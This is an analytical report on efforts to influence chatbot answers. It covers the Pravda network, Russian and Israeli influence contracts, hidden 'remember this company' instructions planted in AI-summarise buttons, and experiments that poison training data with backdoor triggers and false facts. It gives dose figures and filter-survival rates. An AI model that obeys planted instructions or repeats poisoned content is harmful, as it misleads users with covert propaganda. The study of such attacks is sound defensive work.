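People ask about the alliance 2,500 times as often as they ask about the water supplier, but both efforts change the same number of answers, because thousands of established pages already discuss the alliance and hardly any discuss the water supplier. Readers in the town are also easier to persuade, since few of them have heard the arguments before, and persuading each one matters more because a single vote counts for more in a small electorate. Influencing answers about the water supplier takes only a page or two, while influencing answers about the alliance would take hundreds.

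The alliance effort would cover its costs if its text got into 4% of answers, or if changing one reader's view were worth $4,000. That is a lot to pay to persuade an ordinary voter, but not a minister's adviser who asks a chatbot for background before a meeting. The water-supplier effort makes only $500, and an effort on that scale will not change a country's foreign policy. But a large issue contains many obscure questions, such as whether a particular general owns a villa abroad. An actor who cannot shift a chatbot's answer about the alliance may still be able to supply most of what it finds about the general.

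Real cases fit this pattern, though they are weak evidence. Martinez cites a study of 112 start-ups that ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the time when asked about them by name, but mentioned in only 3.32% of answers to general queries about their type of product. Dustin Lloyd, a little-known candidate for Missouri's state legislature, added a page of questions and answers to his campaign website. The Straits Times reports that a chatbot recommended his primary opponent before the change and favoured Lloyd afterwards. Lloyd was campaigning openly, but someone could use the same method to spread lies. With only one answer from before the change and one from after, the difference may also be due to chance. In the Center for Campaign Innovation's study, repeating a question to the same chatbot gave the same favourability rating only 66% of the time.

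### Filters and rivals

Developers can lower the chance that an answer uses planted text. In the invented example, halving that chance for the water-supplier page would eliminate the profit. But filters like those Olmo 3's developers used do not check whether a claim is true, and filtering is unlikely to work equally well in every language. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, suggested in Baker and Bengani (2026), *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, that companies might be able to protect their English-language chatbots but may lack enough specialists in smaller languages. If so, better filters in English would lead some polluters to switch to languages such as Armenian or Latvian.

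Sellers who manipulate AI recommendations may all end up worse off if their rivals do the same. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by asking Bing and Perplexity, an AI search engine, to recommend one of four competing products, while varying how many of the products' pages carried text designed to manipulate the choice. The result was what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. An honest seller could gain by adding such text, however many competitors already had, but when all four used it, each got fewer recommendations than when none did.

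Competition between sellers can eliminate the profit from pollution without stopping it, because any seller who stops alone loses ground to the others. Competition also doesn't restore accurate answers, since two campaigns that plant opposite falsehoods may cancel each other's advantage and still leave the reader misinformed. If a topic is obscure enough, a polluter may have no rivals.

### The contractor and the client

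The best-documented case suggests that exposure, which should be a strong deterrent, sometimes helps the people it exposes. The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm with just over 100 staff, works for Russia's presidential administration. From 2022 it helped run Doppelgänger, a campaign that copied the websites of newspapers such as *Bild* and the *Washington Post* and planted a story in each copy. Researchers exposed the campaign almost immediately, and repeatedly after that. In 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the firm's internal files to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and Delfi Estonia.

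Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a promotional video in the files, made in the style of a film trailer. In it, the SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, sits at a computer in a camouflage-patterned hoodie while the words "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks" appear on screen. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the files and discussed them in Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid*. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the firm's work. In some internal reports, the firm boasted of this coverage before giving any figures for what it had done. Rid concluded that the SDA's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin, and that its main selling point was being named as a dangerous threat. He found its claims too careless to accept even as proof that it had carried out a given operation.

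Other readers of the files came to similar conclusions. Bouchaud and colleagues found that the SDA followed press coverage and Meta's threat reports to judge its own performance. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, concluded that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the SDA had used countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. The files also contain a plan to turn Latvians towards Russia through a "peaceful social revolution", but the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) describes the firm's success in Latvia as limited. These readings all rely on the same leak, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. As Rid says, outsiders can't easily measure the effect either, and a contractor who exaggerates may still have achieved something.

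The 2024 leak did cause trouble for Gambashidze. A Kremlin official demanded to know why he had taken notes at closed meetings, and by June 2025 a colleague was reporting on his movements, according to Laine and colleagues. But the work continued, and in 2026 a second leak revealed plans that included AI systems. One file, translated in the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, describes a German reference site with over 200,000 pages in its database. Each month the staff were to edit 100 articles, promote them in search engines, and use them to "train" six AI platforms, with a target of 500 for the training. The file does not describe the training. It also sets no target for how many AI answers should change, so the agency could meet every listed goal without changing any.

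The firm also counted its audience generously. It claimed 10.6 million views for a false story that Armenia's prime minister had bought a French villa, including about two million from its own contractors' posts. The prime minister then won the June 2026 election decisively. Baker and Bengani also found three websites about Armenia with pages copied from Wikipedia, apparently part of the same effort. A hosting company suspended the sites two days after the vote, too late to protect any voter who had asked a chatbot.

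Exposure should hurt text aimed at chatbots more than it hurt Doppelgänger, because a developer who learns a website's address can block it. But the contractor can still show the client the newspaper article about the site. The legal market has a milder form of this problem. Jordan Haines, who leads the team that built CampSight, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. But Beth Simone Noveck, a Northeastern University professor who studies AI and democracy, said in the Straits Times article that the process is really difficult to control.

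### How far incentives can take the argument

Incentives predict fairly well who will try to plant material and where they will concentrate: obscure topics, smaller languages, and questions that a few valuable people ask. They also predict attempts that the decision rule wouldn't justify, because a contractor collects the fee whether or not any reader changes their mind. A large number of attempts would therefore be poor evidence that planting works.

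The argument cannot provide the numbers needed to apply the rule. None of the 45 studies Martinez reviewed found a technique that, across different products and over time, reliably made AI search tools more likely to find a page or changed what users did afterwards. A motive is also weak evidence about any particular website. The SDA wanted its German reference site to rank well in searches and influence chatbots, but the owner of an honest encyclopedia might want the same.

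## Documented attempts by states, contractors and companies

The leaked Social Design Agency files contain a plan to influence chatbots, but they don't show that any chatbot's answers changed. Most documented cases have a similar gap in the evidence. Published pages are easy to find, but proving that someone wrote them for AI systems usually takes a contract, a leak or an admission. Investigators of real operations also seldom have the comparison they would need to prove that answers changed.

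### The Pravda network

The most closely studied case was made public in February 2024 in *Portal Kombat*, a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign interference online. The agency started from pravda-fr.com, a website that published pro-Kremlin news in French. It used the site's template, icon and server address to find four sister sites, in German, Polish, Spanish and English, and 41 sites named mostly after Ukrainian towns. It also found 147 older sites about places in Russia and Ukraine, the earliest registered in 2013. The older sites mostly carried harmless local news about sport and festivals. Sites created after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were far more political, and often called Ukraine's leaders corrupt or Nazis.

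In a follow-up report, VIGINUM (2024) concluded that TigerWeb, a web development company in Russian-occupied Crimea, played a major role in creating and running the sites. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, worked with the Finnish firm CheckFirst and traced the sites to the same company. According to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), TigerWeb's owner has links to the Russian-backed government of Crimea. The sites also share technical features with Inforos, a network that the United States believes Russian military intelligence runs, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network* (2024). These findings are good evidence of who built the sites, but not of who pays for them or what the client asked for.

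The sites publish nothing original. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, reports from Russian news agencies and notices from official websites, translates them where necessary, and publishes them day and night. In less than three months of 2023, the five newest sites published 152,464 articles, about 1,700 a day. Nobody seems to have checked the translations. One French article, copied from the news agency TASS, called France's foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". The operators chose their sources more carefully, matching them to each country, and VIGINUM saw this selection as the network's real contribution.

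The five sites had few readers, averaging about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The French site had 10,700, and its Telegram channel had 119 subscribers. The sites did better in search, at least for unusual queries. The French site was not among Google's first results for "France Ukraine", but it came top for a narrower query about current events, "leader palestine syndicate". Chatbots that search the web often generate narrow queries like this, so a site with few readers could still supply text for an answer.

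### How large the network is

Published counts of the network's size differ partly because they cover different things. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, counted web addresses, then worked out how many separate sites they led to. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, included the sites about Ukrainian regions in its count.

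| Date | Counted by | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | VIGINUM | 193 sites | Everything, including the older local news sites |
| February 2025 | American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) | 182 addresses, 97 sites | The Pravda sites and a few related ones |
| March 2025 | NewsGuard, in Axios | 150 sites | Includes about 40 Russian-language sites about Ukrainian regions |

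By the narrower measure, the network grew from five addresses in 2023 to 59 in June 2024 and 182 in early 2025. New sites covered much of Africa and Asia, and some focused on a subject rather than a country, such as NATO or President Macron of France. A site about Syria appeared shortly after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

The best-known figure about the network is that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* both give this figure, citing NewsGuard. But the American Sunlight Project reached the same number by extrapolating from a 2025 sample, not by counting articles from 2024. Its researchers counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in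 48 hours in January or early February. They multiplied the average of 213.4 articles per site by 97 sites and extended the result to a full year.

Ten sites is a small sample when the sites differ so much. One of them, in Serbian, published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles counted, and without it the same method would give about 2 million articles a year. But the sample did not include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The project therefore thinks its total is too low. It is probably right, but the estimate is only precise enough to show that the network publishes millions of articles a year.

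Many of those articles are copies of each other. Most sites have a button that switches to English, and the researchers found identical stories on the English pages for North Korea and Syria. The copying increases the article count much faster than it adds new text. Developers who remove duplicates, as Olmo 3's did, would discard many of the copies.

### Links from Wikipedia and X

The network also reached some sources that people and AI systems rely on more. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported 1,907 links to its sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Of these links, 79% were on the Russian and Ukrainian Wikipedias, and only 133 were on the English Wikipedia. Most of the links pointed to crimea-news.com, one of the older local sites, and many could have been added by editors who simply wanted a source for a regional election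 or an official's biography.

Some links look more suspicious. In December 2023, a user added two pravda-fr.com articles as sources to a French Wikipedia article about a naval operation in the Red Sea, the day after it was created. VIGINUM traced both sources to pro-Russian Telegram channels. A reader who checked the footnotes would have found what looked like a French news site and might not have realised that the text came from Telegram. VIGINUM did not show that the user worked for the network.

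DFRLab and CheckFirst found links to the network in 153 Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to misleading posts on X. Most of these notes used the links to expose a false claim. About 25 dealt with fabricated videos claiming that Ukraine had paid Hollywood actors such as Ben Stiller. A count of links therefore overstates how much people trust the sites, because it includes links from debunkings as well as endorsements.

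DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reported that the network was still increasing its output despite having been exposed, and that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of its English pages by November 2025.

### Whether the network was built for AI systems

The American Sunlight Project suspected that the network was flooding the web with propaganda so that language models would absorb it, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for this. Its main evidence was that the sites publish thousands of articles a day but are unpleasant to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. The group concluded that the most likely audience was automated. It also noted that the network began in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

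The timing is weak evidence. VIGINUM found that 41 sites with nearly the same design had appeared between April and December 2022, all but the last of them in the months before ChatGPT's release or the weeks around it. The only event in February 2023 was the registration of the German site's address, and that site published nothing until June. Whoever expanded the network into Western languages was reusing an existing system. The sites' bad design is not much better evidence, since a contractor who must deliver many articles cheaply has little reason to fix the scrolling.

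DFRLab goes further and calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape chatbots' answers. It points to the English site's sitemap, a directory that helps crawlers find every page. By contrast, Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, built many pages whose text appears only after a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl's program collected them without their text. The people behind Pravda evidently wanted crawlers to read their pages, but the sitemap doesn't show that they were targeting chatbots, because any publisher who wants to rank in Google's results would provide one.

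The network's choice of addresses counts against the idea that it was designed mainly to get into AI systems. Most of its sites are now subdomains of news-pravda.com, which researchers have been publishing since 2024, and an AI company can block nearly all of them with a single blocklist entry. An operator mainly trying to get past AI developers' filters would probably have spread the sites across many unrelated domains.

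The American Sunlight Project also considered two explanations that involve human readers. The network may be trying to saturate the web so that people, including journalists and Wikipedia editors, come across its stories. It may also be exploiting the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more readily after seeing it several times. The project did not treat these two explanations and an effort to influence chatbots as mutually exclusive.

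The motive of billing a sponsor could explain some features of these sites that the other explanations cannot. During the 48 hours of the count, the Guinea-Bissau site published three articles and the Cameroon site five. The Basque site seemed to carry nothing specific to Basque communities. Sites like these can have little effect on a language model or public opinion, but they lengthen the list of places that a contractor can show a client. The Social Design Agency behaved in much this way. There is no comparable leak from TigerWeb, so this is only an argument by analogy.

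The network's operators probably welcome any effect on chatbots, and by now they must have read that they are having one. This claim is weaker than DFRLab's, but the evidence supports it better. It also leads to a different forecast. Better filters might persuade the operators to stop if AI systems were their main target, but if influencing chatbots is a bonus, the articles will keep coming whether or not any chatbot uses them.

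There is some evidence that chatbots use the network's text in their answers. In March 2025 DFRLab and CheckFirst prompted ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about the network. All four displayed its content without warning the user, even when they listed reports exposing the network among their sources. ChatGPT also cited news-pravda.com to an analyst who had asked for a statistic about transgender people, a question unrelated to Russia. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of its tests, a rate that other researchers dispute.

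The Pravda sites copy all their content, so the same claims usually exist on Telegram or in a Russian state outlet, and often in Western articles that debunk them. A chatbot may therefore have been able to find them without the network. The network's copies may matter most in languages where the Pravda site has the only translation.

### John Mark Dougan and Storm-1516

John Mark Dougan, a former sheriff's deputy from Florida who fled to Moscow in 2016, made the clearest statement of intent from anyone in Russian propaganda. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan is not known to run the Pravda network, though readers can easily take his remark as an admission about it because NewsGuard publicised the remark in the same report that accused the network of influencing chatbots. The remark does show that the idea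 was circulating among propagandists in Moscow and that he was willing to recommend it in public.

Researchers at NewsGuard and Clemson University have linked Dougan to a large group of fake American news sites, including *DC Weekly* and *Chicago Chronicle*. Most of the articles are ordinary news rewritten by software, which helps disguise a few fabricated stories. In late 2023 *DC Weekly* published a false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid money. The claim reached members of the US Congress through social media, not through a chatbot.

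Some of these invented stories come from Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that specialises in staged videos. Typically an actor poses as a witness or whistleblower, an obscure account posts the video, a fake news site reports it, and influencers share the report. In September 2024 a website posing as a San Francisco television station falsely reported that Kamala Harris, then running for president, had injured a girl in a hit-and-run years before. The method resembles the one the KGB used for the AIDS story, except that the operators now create their own news outlet instead of finding a newspaper willing to print the story.

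Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group, set up the Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021. It presents itself as a human rights organisation and publishes "investigations" that accuse Western and Ukrainian officials of terrible crimes. Because it sounds like a charity and its publications read like research reports, a retrieval system that rates pages by their form could easily treat it as a reliable source.

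The text in these cases was certainly published, and chatbots have repeated some of the stories, but there is little evidence that it was written for chatbots. The foundation is older than ChatGPT, and a staged video is an odd choice for influencing a system that mostly processes text. Dougan's sites are the most likely exception, because of what he said in Moscow. Even so, he said it more than a year after the fake newspaper *DC Weekly* had reached American politicians directly.

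### Israel's contract for "GPT framing"

American law requires anyone who tries to influence public opinion in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file the contract. This disclosure rule produced the best evidence of intent in any state-backed case. On 18 September 2025 a new company called Clock Tower X registered as an agent of Israel. Its owner is Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Israel hired the company through the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group.

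Most of the contract concerned ordinary advertising. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) describes a $6 million deal running to the end of 2025. Every month the company had to produce at least 100 pieces of content and 5,000 variants of them, mostly for young people on platforms such as TikTok, and deliver 50 million paid views. The contract also called for the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war*. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using websites to influence chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude.

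The newspaper found 11 such sites. Allyvia presents the alliance with Israel as good for Americans, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal is presented as a fact-checking site. Market Brew, a search and AI modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, helped design them. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), the team built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it drew on the sites' content. Such a test makes sense only if the sites were meant at least partly for chatbots. The human audience was small. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* reported that the video on Allyvia's homepage had 364 views at the time.

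Some of the material may fall into data voids, which are topics that few other sources cover. For example, an Allyvia article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed with the Justice Department in February argued that a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel would fit President Trump's preference for dealing with countries one at a time.

The budget has grown, but the filings don't show how much of it is spent on influencing chatbots. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) reported that Havas would pay it $4.5 million a month from April to October, three times the original monthly rate. The filing labels all seven payments "Digital Advertising", describes the purpose as a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, and does not mention GPT or AI. Headline figures for the whole contract are therefore a poor guide to what Israel is spending to change AI answers, since a few websites cost very little compared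 with hundreds of millions of paid views.

Evidence of an effect is mixed. A few weeks into the American and Israeli war on Iran, reporters at the Washington Examiner tried and failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the sites. Anthropic told them it regularly reviews cases where Claude presents low-quality sources and works to reduce them. In July 2026 Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. The answer was yes, and its top source was Allyvia, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), an article its publisher researched and drafted partly with Claude.

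The single Perplexity test shows that the chatbot used the planted text, but not that the text changed its answer. Many American politicians and think tanks also favour military cooperation with Israel, so Perplexity might have said yes without Allyvia. Asking the question many times with the site blocked and many times with it available could show whether the text made a difference.

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that he had not hidden anything, and all the sites do state in their footers that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of Israel. Visitors to Allyvia can read this notice, but people who asked Perplexity got the argument with no sign that a government had paid for the answer's top source. The American disclosure law depends on people reading the page that carries the notice, and retrieval often removes the need to visit it.

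He also defended the work itself, saying it was ethical to put accurate information into AI systems because those systems shape what the public believes. Any government could say the same of its own material. This argument might justify a page that corrects a false rumour, but it is a poor defence of eleven sites with separate identities, which make one client look like eleven independent sources.

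### A think tank without researchers

Another of Israel's American contractors, the New York production company Piro, went further in writing for chatbots. Between 6 and 14 August 2026, a website named the Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* (2026) revealed that the institute existed only as a website, with no address, no named staff and apparently no legal registration anywhere. Piro had registered the site with the Justice Department as material distributed for the Israeli government.

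*124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes how nearly every headline on the site was a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The site ran on a commercial platform designed to get content cited by AI tools. On 12 and 13 August it released 73 reports, more than any human audience could be expected to read. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the site was aimed at AI tools, though not as strong as Clock Tower X's contract. Piro's paperwork, quoted in 404 Media's *Israel is running a synthetic think tank to influence AI search results*, refers to audience research, scriptwriting and distribution on "digital and social media platforms".

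The reports show how planted text can be slanted without being plainly false. They cite the World Bank, United Nations agencies and Amnesty International, and use the neutral tone of academic research. The slant comes from repetition and selection. Twenty of them note that no court has reached a final verdict when human rights organisations accuse Israel of genocide or apartheid. Fifty-five attribute casualty or aid figures to "a party to the events", a phrase they use for both Israeli and Palestinian figures. One study of antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of European news outlets appears 454 times across 88 reports.

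A fact-checker checking these sentences one at a time might find little to correct. A filter for known falsehoods would miss them for the same reason, and a quality classifier like Olmo 3's might even score them higher for their question-and-explanation format.

YAC News reports that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have between them cited material from the Israeli campaigns. If any of them used a Hanover report, it must have come from retrieval, because a few weeks after publication is much too soon for the report to have been used in training. Margaret DeReus, who directs the Institute for Middle East Understanding, a pro-Palestinian group, told 404 Media that the effort was not working, because American support for Palestinians had surged anyway. She may be right about public opinion as a whole, but the surge doesn't show what opinion would have been without the campaign, and the reports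 had been online for only a few weeks.

### Companies that want recommendations

Commercial attempts are the easiest to find, because agencies openly advertise generative engine optimization. Much of it is legitimate, such as a manufacturer putting clear specifications on its own website. It becomes pollution when an agency invents reviews or publishes the same praise on many sites that look independent. In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reportedly exposed services that did this for paying customers in China.

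Some companies have targeted the memory where an AI assistant stores facts about a user for later conversations, rather than the public web. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described websites with buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The link behind the button also contained an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days they found more than 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies, most of them legitimate businesses.

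The intent is clear, because the instruction is written for the assistant and the user is not supposed to notice it. The effect is less certain. Microsoft's count of instructions does not show how many people clicked, how many assistants obeyed, or whether anyone bought something as a result. Unlike the other cases, this method affects only the user whose assistant stores the false memory, whereas a false page in a search index may affect everyone who asks. The memory could, however, influence that user's answers for months on subjects unrelated to the original page.

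Thomas Germain's hot-dog article is still the clearest evidence that planted text changed an answer. Germain made up the ranking, so at first neither Google nor ChatGPT could have taken it from anywhere else. Clock Tower X had far more money, but it was promoting opinions that many people already held and published. When a chatbot repeats one of those opinions, it is hard to tell whose page influenced the answer.

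## Experiments that plant text in training data

Researchers who train their own models can avoid this problem. They train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with planted documents mixed in, then ask both the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the planted documents are the cause. Very few people can afford to train commercial-scale models this way, so almost everything known about planted training text comes from small models.

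### The first demonstrations

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can put different images there. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets.

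Wikipedia had a different weakness, because developers train on periodic snapshots and the program that takes them visits articles in a predictable order. Someone who edits an article just before the program arrives gets the edit into the snapshot, where it stays even though volunteers usually revert vandalism on the live page within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. They warned Wikipedia and the maintainers of ten image datasets, six of which adopted the checks they recommended. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

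The Wikipedia attack probably matters less now. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the text in an earlier Olmo training set, so an attacker who could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia could have reached about 0.27% of the whole set. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's main mix, so reaching 6.5% of their text would affect less than 0.003% of the mix.

The 0.27% figure comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), who studied how planted text affects models. They trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Poison made up 0.1% of the training text, and the models then went through ordinary post-training. The team tested four attacks. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish, reveal its instructions or comply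 with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and used planted conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to its rival, or always got a factual comparison wrong.

Post-training removed the backdoor for harmful requests, but the other three attacks still had a measurable effect. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both.

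A propagandist would prefer the attack without a trigger, since it affects everyone who asks about the subject. But it used a planting rate of 0.1%, which means a billion planted tokens for every trillion in the training set. Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates only for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001%, so they did not find out how little text would change a model's comparisons.

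### What 250 documents can do

The best-known result in this field came in October 2025 from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each one's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to train the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

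The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. This was surprising because earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, which would have made the largest models the hardest to poison.

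The experiment installed a backdoor, so a user who never types the trigger gets ordinary answers. It did not try to change what a model says about any subject. A trigger probably needs very little text because the phrase appears almost nowhere else, which makes the poisoned documents almost the only evidence in the training data about what should follow it. In this respect, a trigger is close to a perfect data void. By contrast, someone who wants a model to blame NATO for the war in Ukraine has to outweigh much of what others have written about it.

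Reports on propaganda sometimes overlook this distinction. In its April 2026 article on the Pravda network, DFRLab cited the study as evidence that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of "very large" models. It also argued that the Pravda pages in Common Crawl will almost certainly skew future answers about matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. They might, but the 250-document result is not evidence for this, because those pages install no trigger and many other documents cover the same subjects. The study's largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was also not very large compared with the Llama model that DFRLab examined, which has 405 billion.

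DFRLab also described full retraining as the only remedy. But Souly and colleagues tested another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that it slowly weakened as they kept training the model on clean text.

Souly and colleagues wrote that they had not demonstrated a complete attack, because they had not put the poisoned models through realistic post-training. Anthropic's summary calls the behaviours "low-stakes" and leaves open whether the pattern extends to larger models or more complex behaviour. It adds that the number of documents is not an attacker's main difficulty, because anyone who could guarantee one page a place in the training data could make that page longer.

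### Making a model accept a false claim

Two experiments give a rough idea of how many documents it takes to plant a false fact instead of a trigger. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training finished models further on machine-written documents that presented false facts as true. The models typically began to accept a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and wildly implausible facts took more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar test of 40 false facts on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model accepted 8% of the facts with one document per fact, 28% with 100 documents, and only 32% with 500.

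The two experiments measured acceptance differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Neither reproduces pretraining. The models were trained on the planted documents after pretraining, without trillions of other tokens to dilute them, which should make planting a false claim easier. But a finished model has usually learned the truth already, which should make it harder.

Models may also be more likely to learn false claims that are consistent with one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory documents tend to favour the correct answer, and attributes this to random errors having no pattern to learn. A model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer to random errors 59% of the time, although smaller ones did no better than chance. Falsehoods that fit together do have a pattern,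 so by this argument training would not weed them out. A campaign that tells one story everywhere may therefore influence a model more than the same number of unrelated mistakes would. This is still mostly theory, and the models were small.

A team led by Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone in New York, worried about medical AI systems learning from unchecked web text. In January 2025 the team (Alber, Yang and colleagues) described a simulated attack in *Nature Medicine*. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), on the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises the study. The team used a language model to write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours and put some of them into the Pile, a public training dataset. In one test they replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation.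 Harmful output rose by 4.8%, according to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

TechSpot reports another figure for the same dose: more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Language models make medical errors even without poisoned data, so only the increase over a clean model's error rate measures the effect of the planted articles. That increase may overstate what patients would see, since *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the prompts as adversarial. The same review reports that the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

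These articles needed no trigger, unlike the 250 documents, and TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also became more harmful on medical topics the articles had not covered. But the team put the articles directly into the dataset, so the experiment does not show whether the articles would have reached it from the web.

The team also estimated that 40,000 articles, costing less than $100 to generate, would do the same to a model with 70 billion parameters. That is twenty times the 2,000 articles in the experiment, because the larger model's training set had twenty times as many tokens. The estimate therefore assumes that the effect depends on the share of poisoned text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered instead. If this held for vaccine claims as well, 2,000 articles might be enough for a model of any size. However, they tested only backdoors, so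 their finding may not apply to vaccine claims.

### Getting comments into the training data

All these experimenters placed the poison in the training data themselves. Very little poison posted on the open web would get that far. Graf and colleagues put the chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page would reach the final dataset at about 0.13%, multiplying their rates for pages with comments, text extraction and filtering (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages at the first rate (250 ÷ 0.0013) or about 170,000 at the second.

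Either number overstates the work, because most of the 190,000 pages have no comments and a program could skip them immediately. It would post somewhat over 6,000 comments. However, the estimate counts every page with comments, and in a breakdown of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429 allowed people to post without an account. If an attacker used only those, and they survived filtering as often as the rest, the program would have to search about 820,000 pages.

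The 5.5% filtering rate is the share of pages that passed all three filtering steps. Simple rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest. The language filter presumably removed pages mainly because they were not in English, so an attacker who used only English pages could get up to two and a half times as many through as the estimate suggests.

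Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite their planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had got through, but survival did not rise significantly. One comment that passed the quality filter stated that gravity does not exist in Australia. Whether a comment survives seems to depend on the page around it.

An attacker might prefer to buy advertising space to avoid comment moderators, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in the more than one million advertising slots they examined on archived pages. A script normally loads the advert after the page opens, so Common Crawl's program misses it, as it missed the text on Glassbridge's pages. Even when the team opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, none of the advertising text they could extract came from an advertiser.

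Graf and colleagues also compared their 0.13% figure with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data, which is 0.067%. This comparison exaggerates the scale of the attack because it assumes that someone comments on every page that accepts comments, and counts a page with one planted remark of about 37 words as equal to a whole Wikipedia article.

### Rewriting removes triggers but keeps claims

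Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned text. They planted several kinds in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

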